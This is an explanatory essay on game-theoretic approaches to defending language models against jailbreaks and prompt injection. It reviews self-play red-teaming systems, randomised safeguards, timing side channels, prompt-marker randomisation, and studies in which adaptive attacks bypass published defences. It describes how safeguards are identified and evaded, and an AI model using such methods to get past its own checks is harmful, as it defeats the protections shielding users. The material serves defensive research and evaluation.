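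## Prompt attacks and the zero-sum assumption

Prompt attacks are far easier to study than terrorist attacks because testers can send thousands of them to a copy of the target. A jailbreak is text meant to make a language model break its rules, and a prompt injection is text hidden in a web page, email or other data to redirect the model. Several research teams now train language models to attack and defend against each other. The teams disagree about whether the attacker's payoff should be the exact opposite of the defender's.

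### Zero-sum games between language models

In 2023, Chengdong Ma and colleagues proposed an early version of this approach, the Red-teaming Game (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Their solver follows PSRO. In 2025, Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu modelled jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first. If the two sides' payoffs are exactly opposed, both kinds of model give the defender the same guarantee.

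*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the zero-sum idea in a training system called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. As the defender, it replies to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the result.

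### Why no prompt should succeed at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game. The judge gives a harmful reply −1 and a safe reply between 0 and 1, with 0 for a plain refusal. The defender tries to maximise the score and the attacker tries to minimise it. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at a Nash equilibrium, some prompt gets a harmful reply and scores −1.
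2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score can't be higher than −1.
3. A defender that refuses every request scores at least 0, so the defender could do better by switching to that strategy.
4. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching, so no such prompt exists.

Unlike the defender in the two-filter example, this defender sees the attack before it acts. Because it can choose a reply for each prompt separately and always has a safe one available, it can protect itself without randomising.

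The guarantee requires an exact equilibrium over every possible prompt. Suppose instead that neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The defender's current score is then at least −ε, because refusing everything would score at least 0. No prompt can lower the defender's score by more than ε, so the defender scores at least −2ε on every prompt. With ε = 0.05, a prompt could still get a harmful reply 10 per cent of the time and a refusal otherwise. Confirming that ε is this small would require finding the best attack among all possible texts, which no training run can guarantee.

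The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a helpful one, the defender has an incentive to give that reply at equilibrium.

### A stronger equilibrium

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt's score is an average over possible replies. For a defender like this, the proof shows only that this average is not negative. Suppose the best reply to some prompt scores 0.8 and a harmful reply scores −1. A defender that gives a harmful reply four times in nine and the best reply otherwise will average (5/9) × 0.8 − 4/9 = 0. If another prompt already limits the defender to an average of 0, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this one. The defender's behaviour is therefore compatible with a Nash equilibrium, although it would be dangerous if anyone sent the prompt.

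*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) rules this out with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any reply the defender might give must then score at least as well as refusing, so a harmful reply has zero probability.

This argument does not use the attacker's payoff, so the stronger of the two theorems does not need the zero-sum assumption. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as the defender has a safe reply to every prompt and always chooses a best reply.

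In practice, the attacker's payoff still matters because it determines which weaknesses the attacker's prompts exploit during training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so the defender learns from whichever prompts its training partner sends.

### The rewards used in training

Both systems use more complicated rewards than the theorems assume. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The totals are as follows.

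| Request | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − r |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + r |

Harmless replies score above zero and harmful ones below zero only if h is larger than r. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores zero, so the theorems no longer rule it out. If r is larger, refusing a harmless request scores below zero, so the proofs can no longer use refusal as a safe fallback.

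The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score, plus a bonus for correctly formatting its output. In MAGIC, the two players' payoffs therefore sum to this bonus, which depends only on the attacker's output, so the game passes the earlier test for strategically zero-sum games. Self-RedTeam also rewards the attacker for preserving the original request's intent, which again depends only on the attacker's output. Its defender has a format bonus too, but a defender that always follows the format gets the same bonus whatever the attacker does.

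Liu and colleagues interpret these bonuses as soft limits on the strategies each player may use. On that reading, their theorem covers only attackers who stay within the limits, but a real attacker may exceed them.

### Results from zero-sum training

The trained models are safer than before but still far from meeting the guarantee. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on disguised harmful requests from the public test collection WildJailbreak. Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 37 per cent. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks, with the same supplementary data, reduced it only to 51 per cent.

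Self-play also made the attacks more varied. A single tactic accounted for 86 per cent of the trained attacker's prompts when the defender stayed fixed, but no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent when both roles learned together. This fits the theory, because a single attack is always among the best responses to a fixed defender, so an attacker has little reason to vary its approach until the defender adapts.

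MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender and trains each in turn while the other stays frozen. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Wen and colleagues report that attack success on disguised WildJailbreak requests fell from 70 to 20 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Self-RedTeam. The model still answered 97 per cent of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 99 per cent.

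The judge that supplied MAGIC's training rewards also scored most of these tests, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning that judge's scoring tendencies. A different judge, GPT-4o, scored a set of automated attacks that searched for weaknesses in the trained model. Two of the strongest still often succeeded: TAP 36 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent, and AutoDAN-turbo 55 per cent, down from 75 per cent.

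In MAGIC, freezing the attacker instead of training it alongside the defender lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 20 to 13 per cent. But it also lowered the share of ordinary harmless requests that the defender answered in another test, from 95 to 81 per cent.

### The gibberish problem

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that an attacker whose payoff is the exact opposite of the defender's has too easy a task. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. A defender that responds with gibberish does neither, so a zero-sum attacker can win by confusing it, without ever obtaining harmful help. The defender then gets little practice against more serious attacks.

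AdvGame gives the attacker its own goal, which is to get a compliant answer when the original request is harmful and a deflection when it is harmless. In both cases, the attacker must make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish doesn't achieve this.

The problem comes from how the defender scores its losses. Suppose a confusing prompt produces gibberish half the time and a persuasive prompt produces harmful help a fifth of the time. If both outcomes count as complete failures, a zero-sum attacker will choose the confusing prompt. If gibberish counts as only a tenth as bad as harmful help, the confusing prompt is worth 0.05 and the persuasive one 0.2, so the attacker will choose the persuasive prompt. The defender could therefore fix the problem by scoring its losses more accurately, while keeping the game zero-sum.

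The objection is also weaker against Self-RedTeam's rewards than against a zero-sum version of AdvGame. If Self-RedTeam's judge classifies gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, a gibberish reply to a harmless request earns the defender h + r, its highest score. A gibberish reply to a harmful request earns the defender h − r, which is 2h more than a harmful answer would earn. The attacker therefore has little to gain from gibberish replies.

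### Attack success and compliance in AdvGame

The table gives results for AdvGame's main version and its comparison models as percentages. PAIR is an automated attack that revises its prompt after each failure. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless requests written to look harmful.

| Model | Success of disguised WildJailbreak requests | Success of PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
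|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| With Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 37.2 | 98.4 |
| With AdvGame | 8.5 | 7.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 58.6 | 42.5 | 98.8 |
| With Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 23.7 | 72.8 |
| With AdvGame | 6.4 | 9.1 | 69.9 |

AdvGame made both models much harder to attack, but the Llama model stopped answering nearly a third of the harmless requests. This drop occurred only on requests deliberately written to look suspicious. On XSTest, a set of ordinary questions that contain alarming words, the Llama model's compliance rose from 84 to 88 per cent.

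The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama need particular caution. Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves using the published code and found that it answered 73 per cent of the harmless requests, while Liu and colleagues report 94 per cent for their own version. The two teams also used different judges.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs. AdvGame also uses separate models for attack and defence, and its judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each one alone. It ran for up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four of the same type. Another version of AdvGame kept the attacker's separate goal but used individual scores and a different learning algorithm. On Qwen, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.3 per cent for this version and 8.5 per cent for the main one. Changes unrelated to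 the zero-sum question can therefore make a large difference.

AdvGame's theory gives another reason to doubt that opposed payoffs are the decisive factor. Paulus and colleagues show that the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so the defender's ideal strategy doesn't depend on the attacker's. As in MAGIC, the attacker's goal matters because it changes which prompts the defender trains on.

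### Agents that use tools

A language model that can send emails or make purchases can fail in more ways than a chatbot. It may obey an injected instruction, or resist the attack but fail to finish the user's task. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) models this as a general-sum game in which the attacker can plant several injections during one task and adapt each to the agent's earlier actions. The payoffs below assume that the attacker's output is in a valid format, which earns the attacker 0.05 if the attack fails.

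| Outcome | Attacker | Defender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attack fails and the agent completes the task | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Attack fails and the agent does not complete the task | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.15 |

The sum varies because the attacker doesn't care whether the user's task gets done. An exactly opposed attacker would care, and against an agent that would otherwise finish its task safely, it would gain 1.2 by preventing completion and 2 by taking control. Sabotage that works half the time would therefore be worth more to it than a takeover attempt that works less than 30 per cent of the time. As the defender got better at resisting takeovers, this attacker would turn to sabotage.

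CoER's attacker keeps trying to take control, which suits a defender worried mainly about theft or unauthorised actions. But the defender gets no practice against an attacker who only wants to disrupt its work.

These payoffs also determine how much risk the defender should accept. Suppose an agent always completes its task unless an attack succeeds, which happens with probability s. Continuing is worth 1 − 2s, while abandoning the task is worth −0.2, so the agent should continue unless s exceeds 60 per cent. A bank might want the agent to stop at 1 per cent, which would require a penalty of about 119 for a successful attack, instead of 1.

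### Where CoER's improvement came from

CoER first trains the attacker on examples of successful attacks, then trains the attacker and defender against each other. Finally, the defender learns to imitate stronger models that completed tasks safely while CoER's trained attackers tried to redirect them. The table gives average results on 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker.

| Defender | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
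|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| After game training | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| After imitation training | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Imitation accounts for about 26 of the 41 percentage points by which attack success fell. The game still contributed to the imitation stage, because it supplied both the defender's starting point and the attackers used to collect the demonstrations. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting point and the attackers while keeping the stronger models and the amount of data the same.

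| Defender's starting point | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Game-trained model | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Each ingredient helped on its own, and combining them worked best. This experiment changes the starting point and the data, so it can't show whether general-sum payoffs work better than zero-sum ones.

The 0.2 per cent figure comes from tests with a single frozen attacker model. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote adaptive attacks, the attack success rate fell from 37.4 per cent to 15.8 after game training, then to 14.1 after imitation. Game training produced most of the improvement there.

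### ARLAS and GPT-Red

ARLAS, which Zizhao Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an attacker and a web-browsing agent together. It keeps earlier attackers as opponents for the agent, so that the agent doesn't forget how to stop old attacks as it learns to stop new ones. CoER also keeps earlier defenders as opponents for the attacker. In a single run before the imitation stage, safe task completion was 51.7 per cent with no earlier opponents, 52.2 or 52.7 per cent when only one side faced them, and 54.1 per cent when both did. These differences are too small for one run to show whether earlier opponents help.

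OpenAI built a much larger system, GPT-Red, partly because its latest models had already saturated common robustness tests, according to its July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). The research paper, also called *GPT-Red* (2026), describes the scale of its self-play training as unprecedented for a single run focused on safety. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red trained alongside varied defender models, and OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that this model failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

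That is useful evidence for training against a strong attacker, but other changes between the two models may have contributed. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several turns, so the result applies mainly to prompt injection. The use of self-play also doesn't show that the game is zero-sum, because attackers and defenders can train together whether or not their interests are exactly opposed.

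### Legitimate users

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame all reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request. A real jailbreaker usually gains nothing from such a refusal. The reward represents legitimate users, who would otherwise be missing from the game, and prevents the defender from learning to refuse everything.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested another safety method, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model but reduced its compliance with the harmless XSTest questions from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. But counting false refusals as gains for the attacker amounts to assuming that legitimate requests look as suspicious as possible, when most look ordinary. An exception is an attacker who plants text in a document to make an assistant refuse to help its owner, since that attacker does profit from false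 refusals.

Niklas Pfister and colleagues instead separate attackers from legitimate users in their 2025 D-SEC model, which also covers attacks that take several steps. Their data came from Gandalf, an online game in which people try to make a language model reveal a password. The team released 279,000 of the players' attacks and combined them with data from legitimate use. They found that defences built into the model, such as extra instructions, can make its answers less useful even when it refuses nothing, so counting refusals can understate how much a defence harms legitimate users. Gandalf's players were real people who adapted to each defence, but they all wanted a password and had little to lose by failing, whereas criminals may have other goals and more to lose.

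Accounting for legitimate users need not make a defender's problem much harder to solve. Suppose that in the two-filter example, filter 1 wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate requests and filter 2 blocks 1 per cent, and that each mistake causes a twentieth of the loss from a successful attack. With 100 legitimate requests for every attack, filter 1 adds 0.1 to the loss per attack and filter 2 adds 0.05. Like the running cost in the earlier filter-cost example, these added losses do not change the best mix, and the loss per attack rises from 0.4 to 0.47.

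The answer changes abruptly when attacks are rare. Above 1,000 legitimate requests per attack, filter 1's extra mistakes add more than 0.5 to the defender's loss per attack, which outweighs its advantage against attack 1, so the defender should always run filter 2. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests can't show this, because it doesn't reflect how common attacks are in real use.

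Legitimate users also bring back hidden information, because the defender can read a prompt but may not know who sent it. The same question about a medicine could come from a nurse or a poisoner. If a share m of the people who send a prompt are attackers, the expected harm from answering is m times the harm of a successful attack, and the expected harm from refusing is 1 − m times the harm of a wrongly blocked request. With the values above, the defender should refuse if m is more than about 4.8 per cent. An attacker who imitates legitimate users closely enough can keep m below that level. The defender then does best to answer, even though some attacks will succeed.

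### Attackers' goals and costs

Prompt attackers have different goals. The scenarios in OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red included fraudulent payments, stolen credentials and disabled security settings, according to The Hacker News. An attack success rate counts all successful attacks equally, although a fraudulent payment may harm the victim far more than a copied staff directory. A defender who uses this rate as the loss can make the same mistake as in the earlier triple-harm game, where the mix that minimised the success rate could lose twice as much as the maximin strategy. Using the defender's actual losses avoids this mistake and does not require knowing the attacker's goals.

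Attackers also have to pay for their attempts. If each attempt costs k dollars and independently succeeds with probability s, an attacker who keeps trying until one works will spend k/s dollars on average. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.2 per cent, k is 1 dollar and a success is worth 1,000 dollars. The attacker then spends 500 dollars on average, so the attack is worthwhile. If each attempt also needs a new account, raising k to 5 dollars, the average rises to 2,500 dollars and the attack is no longer profitable. Cutting the success rate to a fifth instead would deter this attacker equally well.

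A zero-sum model that omits these costs overstates the attacker's incentive to continue. The defender may then spend too much on protection or block too many legitimate users, but it won't underestimate the attacker's determination.

Relying on deterrence is riskier. An attacker who can reuse a successful prompt pays for only one search. In the example, a 2,500-dollar search becomes worthwhile if the prompt works against three victims, each worth 1,000 dollars to the attacker. An attacker who wants publicity may not care about the expense.

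### When the assumption is safe

The maximin guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, so wrongly assuming opposed interests often just makes the defender too pessimistic. The assumption becomes misleading when the defender's losses are specified incorrectly, or when the defender looks for its weaknesses using an attacker whose reward is badly chosen. The table sorts the cases above by whether the assumption is only pessimistic or misleading.

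| Departure from a zero-sum game | Effect of ignoring it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker earns a format bonus | Harmless | The bonus doesn't change the defender's best reply to any prompt |
| Each attempt costs the attacker money | Pessimistic | Some of the predicted attacks won't happen |
| The attacker gains nothing from false refusals | Pessimistic | Few real requests look as suspicious as the attacker's versions |
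| The attacker doesn't care whether the user's task fails | Pessimistic for planning, misleading for training | The training attacker may turn to sabotage and stop looking for takeovers |
| Gibberish does much less harm than a dangerous answer | Misleading | The defender practises against the wrong attacks |
| Some successful attacks do far more harm than others | Misleading | A low attack success rate can hide a large loss |
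| Blocked requests harm legitimate users | Misleading | The solver may choose a defence that refuses too much |

A defender can correct the last three within a zero-sum game by changing its losses. With sabotage, however, accurate losses may still give the training attacker an unhelpful goal. The defender can therefore use different payoffs for training and for comparing defences. During training, it can use several attackers with different goals, such as one that looks for takeovers and another that tries to disrupt tasks. It can then compare the finished defences by their worst loss across all the attacks found, using the defender's own losses to score every outcome.

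## Deploying a randomised defence and testing it

A solver returns a list of safeguards and a probability for each. The defender then has to build a system that picks safeguards at random with those probabilities, keeps each pick secret and limits what attackers can learn from repeated attempts. The defender also has to test the live system, because the solver's figures are for the modelled game and the real one may differ.

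### Choosing safeguards that look alike

The safeguards need different weaknesses but should look the same from outside. If filter 2 replies more slowly than filter 1, or words its refusals differently, an attacker can work out which filter is running and pick an attack that works against it.

Suppose an attacker in the two-filter example identifies the current filter correctly with probability a before choosing an attack. Against the 40-60 mix, the chosen attack succeeds at a rate of 0.64 if the identification is right and 0.16 if it is wrong, so

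success rate = 0.16 + 0.48a

Random guessing (a = 0.5) gives the usual 0.4, and 80 per cent accuracy gives 0.54. Above about 92 per cent accuracy, the mix is worse than running filter 2 every time. A defender can estimate this accuracy by training a classifier to identify the filter from response times, lengths and wording, although a cleverer attacker might outperform the classifier.

### Response times in moving target defence

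Moving target defence switches a system among several configurations so that what attackers learn about it goes out of date. *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta and Chowdhary, 2026) measured how many configurations stay hidden from an attacker in the same cloud region who only times the responses.

The first system rotated among four versions of the Python programming language. Three had average response times within 0.06 milliseconds of each other, but the fourth was 0.32 to 0.38 milliseconds slower. An attacker who can detect that gap always knows when the fourth version is running, so the rotation hides only which of the other three is in use.

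The second system combined three web servers, three Python versions and three databases, for a total of 27 configurations. Response times differed by up to 13.8 milliseconds between databases, enough to identify which one was running. They did not differ between Python versions, because every request waited about 8 milliseconds for the database whichever version was running. An attacker who can detect differences of 0.1 milliseconds can narrow the 27 configurations down to three.

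The paper reports that nine configurations remain hidden from an attacker with a precision of 1.9 milliseconds. It counts every configuration within 1.9 milliseconds on either side of an observed time, so two of them can differ by more than 1.9 milliseconds. The paper's own definition limits the difference between any two members of the group, and by that definition all nine remain hidden only if the attacker can't detect a difference of 3.2 milliseconds.

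Adding random delays doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can average them out. If one measurement has standard deviation σ, the attacker sends r requests a second, and the defender switches every Δ seconds, the average has a standard error of

σ / √(rΔ)

In the first system, σ was about 1.3 milliseconds. At ten requests a second, switching every minute leaves the attacker with an error of 0.05 milliseconds, far smaller than the gap, while switching every second leaves an error of 0.41 milliseconds, larger than the gap.

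The defender can also drop the configuration that stands out, or hold every response until the slowest configuration would have finished. But response time may not be the only signal. In a simulation with a second measurable signal, the share of configurations that an attacker couldn't tell apart fell from 87 to 13 per cent. The study doesn't cover attackers who time their requests around the switches.

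### Making the draws and limiting attempts

The draws should come from a cryptographically secure random number generator, because an attacker who sees enough past draws from an ordinary generator may be able to calculate the next one. A fixed seed is useful for repeating an experiment, but it makes a live defence predictable.

If switching defences takes little effort, as with filters, the defender should draw a new one at random for every request, because attackers can learn a defence that stays in place. If switching takes a lot of effort, as with servers, the formula above gives a rough limit on how long to keep each defence.

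The defender should also limit the number of attempts an attacker can make. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of working at least once in 35 independent attempts. Limits on each account do little if attackers can open new accounts freely, so the defender may also need to make accounts harder to open or look for similar attempts across accounts.

An attacker should learn as little as possible from a failed attempt. The defender can return the same refusal after the same delay, no matter which safeguard blocked the request, and keep detection scores private.

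### Misleading the attacker

A defender can also give the attacker false feedback. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a harmful goal in one of many ways and a defender who can block only some combinations of goal and disguise. The defender accepts some harmful requests but returns useless answers, so that the attacker mistakes a well-defended combination for a weak one.

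Suppose an attacker has four equally likely goals and ten disguises, and the defender can fully block two combinations of goal and disguise. By the paper's formulas, an attacker who knows the true weaknesses succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the attacker believes the false feedback, the defender can block the expected disguise for two of the four goals, which cuts the success rate to 50 per cent.

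The 50 per cent figure is not a worst-case guarantee, because the misled attacker isn't playing a best response to the real defence. An attacker who checks whether the answers are useful could switch to other disguises, which the defender has left unprotected, and succeed every time, so the deception would have made the defence worse. Wu and colleagues report large reductions in attack success on every model they tested, but only against an attack they had designed themselves. False answers can also harm legitimate users whose requests look suspicious, because they would at least know from a refusal that something went wrong.

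### Randomised prompts

Applications often put a user's text between two markers and instruct the language model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposed polymorphic prompt assembling, which picks a random pair of markers for each request.

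If the attacker knows all n pairs, guesses one, and always succeeds when the guess is right, the overall success rate is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average success rate after a wrong guess)

The team built 84 pairs with an average success rate of at most 5 per cent after a wrong guess, so the formula gives an overall success rate of at most 6.1 per cent. Doubling the number of pairs lowers this limit only to 5.6 per cent, because most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that work even when the attacker doesn't know the markers. At 6.1 per cent per attempt, an attacker with 11 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

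In tests with 1,200 attack samples, attack success ranged from 1.83 per cent on GPT-3.5 to 8.17 per cent on Llama 3. The paper claims that the defence stops over 98 per cent of attacks across models, but its results support that only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The samples were also fixed, not adapted to the defence.

A model may repeat its markers in a reply, and an attacker could reuse them later if they come from a fixed list. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) therefore generates a new pair of markers for every request. The test set had only 16 fixed attack texts. Fourteen of them had only 30 runs for each version of the defence, and the other two had 100 runs each.

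| Attack text and model | Success with a fixed list | Success with new markers |
|---|---|---|
| First text with 100 runs, Llama 3.3 | 88% | 38% |
| Second text with 100 runs, Llama 3.3 | 9% | 0% |
| First text with 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | 38% |

The fall from 88 to 38 per cent is too large to be chance, but the difference on DeepSeek is not statistically significant. For the texts with 30 runs, the paper gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points at a success rate of 50 per cent, but its own formula gives about 17.

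Unpredictability may not have caused the improvement. The attack texts were fixed, and the model never revealed its markers in the 100-run tests on Llama, so the attacks had no leaked markers to reuse. The new markers also have a different format, which may separate the user's text more clearly. A comparison with a single fixed pair in the new format would show how much of the gain comes from randomising.

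The new version does limit the damage from a leak. One attack text made the model repeat its markers in 47 per cent of runs when they came from the fixed list, but never when they were newly generated. Another made the model repeat them in every run of both versions, but a leaked pair of newly generated markers is useless for later requests. Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key to the calculation that generates the markers, so that someone who can read the system's logs can't reproduce them.

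### Choosing answers with a linear program

Randomising can also apply to the model's answers. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, generate several candidate answers to a prompt, add a plain refusal, and score each candidate for helpfulness and risk. A linear program then chooses the probability πᵢ of giving each answer:

- Maximise Σᵢ πᵢ Mᵢ
- subject to Σᵢ πᵢ Δᵢ ≤ T
- and Σᵢ πᵢ = 1, with every πᵢ ≥ 0

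Here Mᵢ and Δᵢ are the answer's extra helpfulness and extra risk compared with refusing, and T is the permitted average risk. If each risk score is off by at most ε, setting the limit at T − 2ε keeps the true average risk at or below T.

Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a risk of 0.3, a cautious one has 0.5 and 0.05, and T is 0.1. The program gives the detailed answer 20 per cent of the time and the cautious one otherwise. Anyone who can repeat the request ten times, with a fresh draw each time, has an 89 per cent chance of getting the detailed answer at least once.

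For systems that must behave predictably, the paper suggests fixing the random seed or always giving the most probable answer. The second option can push the risk above the limit. With T = 0.2, the program gives the detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, so always giving that answer raises the risk to 0.3.

The choice of risk score also matters. When the language model rates its own answers, the scores are logarithms of probabilities, and averaging them can hide a serious risk. For example, an even mix of answers rated 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent likely to be harmful has the same average score as a single answer rated just under 1 per cent, yet if the ratings are right, the mix produces a harmful answer 45 per cent of the time.

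In one test, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the linear program with a simple risk cut-off on 440 unsafe requests, using the same scores from a separate safety model for both. The program chose a safe answer 419 times, and the best cut-off did so 338 times. However, the opponent in their game represents uncertainty about the user's intentions, and the requests were fixed, so the test didn't measure how well the method works against an adaptive attacker.

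### Lessons from randomised image classifiers

Researchers had already tried randomised defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. In 2020, Rafael Pinot and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one against these attacks. In 2021, Laurent Meunier and colleagues showed that the game between classifier and attacker has approximate equilibria when both randomise, and gave algorithms to find a good mixture of classifiers.

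Early tests of randomised classifiers looked promising, but Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed in 2022 that the standard attack was too weak to test them properly. Using an attack designed for randomised classifiers, they found these classifiers more vulnerable than a single classifier trained on adversarial examples.

A simple case shows how the standard method can fail. Suppose a defender chooses between two classifiers with a fair coin toss. An attacker can shift an image by a total distance of 1. Each classifier fails if the image shifts by at least 0.8 in a particular direction, and the two directions are at right angles. An attacker who tries to fool both classifiers at once shifts the image by about 0.71 in each direction and fools neither, so the defence appears perfect. But shifting the image the full distance in one direction fools one classifier, so that attack succeeds half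 the time.

### How weak attacks mislead testers

Any attack that testers find gives only a lower bound on what a defence concedes, as a trained attacker does in PSRO. The next table shows what testers would measure in the two-filter example if they had only one of the two attacks.

| Defence | Tested with attack 1 only | Tested with attack 2 only | Best response | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
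| Always filter 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always filter 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Each filter half the time | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The 40-60 mix | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Testers with only attack 1 would choose filter 1, the worst defence in the table. They would measure an attack success rate of 0.10 for filter 1 and four times that for the optimal mix, but a real attacker could achieve 0.70 against filter 1.

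Running the same attack more times would not correct this error, and even measuring one attack's success rate precisely takes many runs. If an attack fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent.

Nobody can calculate the best response over every possible text, so testers have to train or search for strong attacks and report the highest success rate they find. They should also say which kind of attacker they tested. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes three kinds: attackers who don't know about the defence, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments test the defence only against the first kind, and the paper does not claim robustness against the third.

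### DataSentinel's approximate minimax training

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for prompt injections by approximately solving a minimax problem. The detector is a language model instructed to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. Failure to repeat the key suggests that the model followed instructions hidden in the text, so the system flags the text.

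Training alternates between improving an attack against the current detector and improving the detector against that attack. To save computation, the team used only three rounds and restricted the training attack to one short piece of text shared across all examples. They acknowledge this restriction may weaken the attack. The detector, like co-trained defenders such as Self-RedTeam, therefore trained against an approximate best response.

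In Liu and colleagues' own tests with adaptive attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 6 per cent of injections in all but one case. It missed 87 per cent when the real task and the attacker's task were both to classify the sentiment of a text. They concluded that the detector remained highly effective as long as the two tasks differed.

### Stronger attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including DataSentinel, against attackers with large computing budgets who adapted to each defence. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

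| Defence | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| RPO | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| DataSentinel | Bypassed in every case |

To defeat DataSentinel, the attacker had to evade the detector and make the target model perform a different task. The two tasks were sentiment analysis and spam detection. The detector failed even though the tasks differed, and the model performed the attacker's task with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

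The attacks on the four stand-alone detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) used the detectors' confidence scores as feedback. Hiding them may slow attackers, but it isn't enough. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced, even with limited feedback. On a smaller set of cases, people collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

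The tests differ between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The attackers had generous budgets because the aim was to find out whether each defence could fail, so the results give little indication of how large a budget a real attacker would need. None of the 12 defences randomises among several safeguards as the two-filter defence does, so the study doesn't show how much that would help. Its main lesson for equilibrium defences is that a near-zero attack success rate is little evidence of security unless the attackers had a serious chance to adapt.

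### A checklist for a claimed equilibrium defence

1. **The game.** Find the list of attacks, what each side sees before acting, and the payoffs. Check that the losses reflect real harm and include blocked legitimate requests.
2. **The guarantee.** Ask whether the stated exploitability comes from an exact best response or is only a lower bound from a trained attacker.
3. **Payoff errors.** If the estimated payoffs could be off by d, add 2d to the solver's error.
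4. **The deployed strategy.** Confirm that the live system uses the strategy that the solver's guarantee covers, which for standard CFR is the average and not the last iteration.
5. **The benefit of randomising.** Compare the mix with the best single safeguard under the same attacks.
6. **Secrecy of the draw.** Look for a test that tries to identify the active safeguard from times, lengths, wording and error messages.
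7. **Repeated attempts.** Ask for the chance of at least one success over a realistic series of attempts, and for what happens after each failure.
8. **Strength of the attackers.** They should know everything except the secret keys and the current draw, and include people as well as several automated methods. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the true figure is probably higher.
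9. **Scoring.** The judge that scores the tests should not be the one used in training, and people should check a sample of its decisions.
10. **Sample size.** Look for the number of runs per attack and a margin of error, especially when the reported rate is zero.
11. **Independence.** Give more weight to tests by people who didn't build the defence, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its safeguards change.
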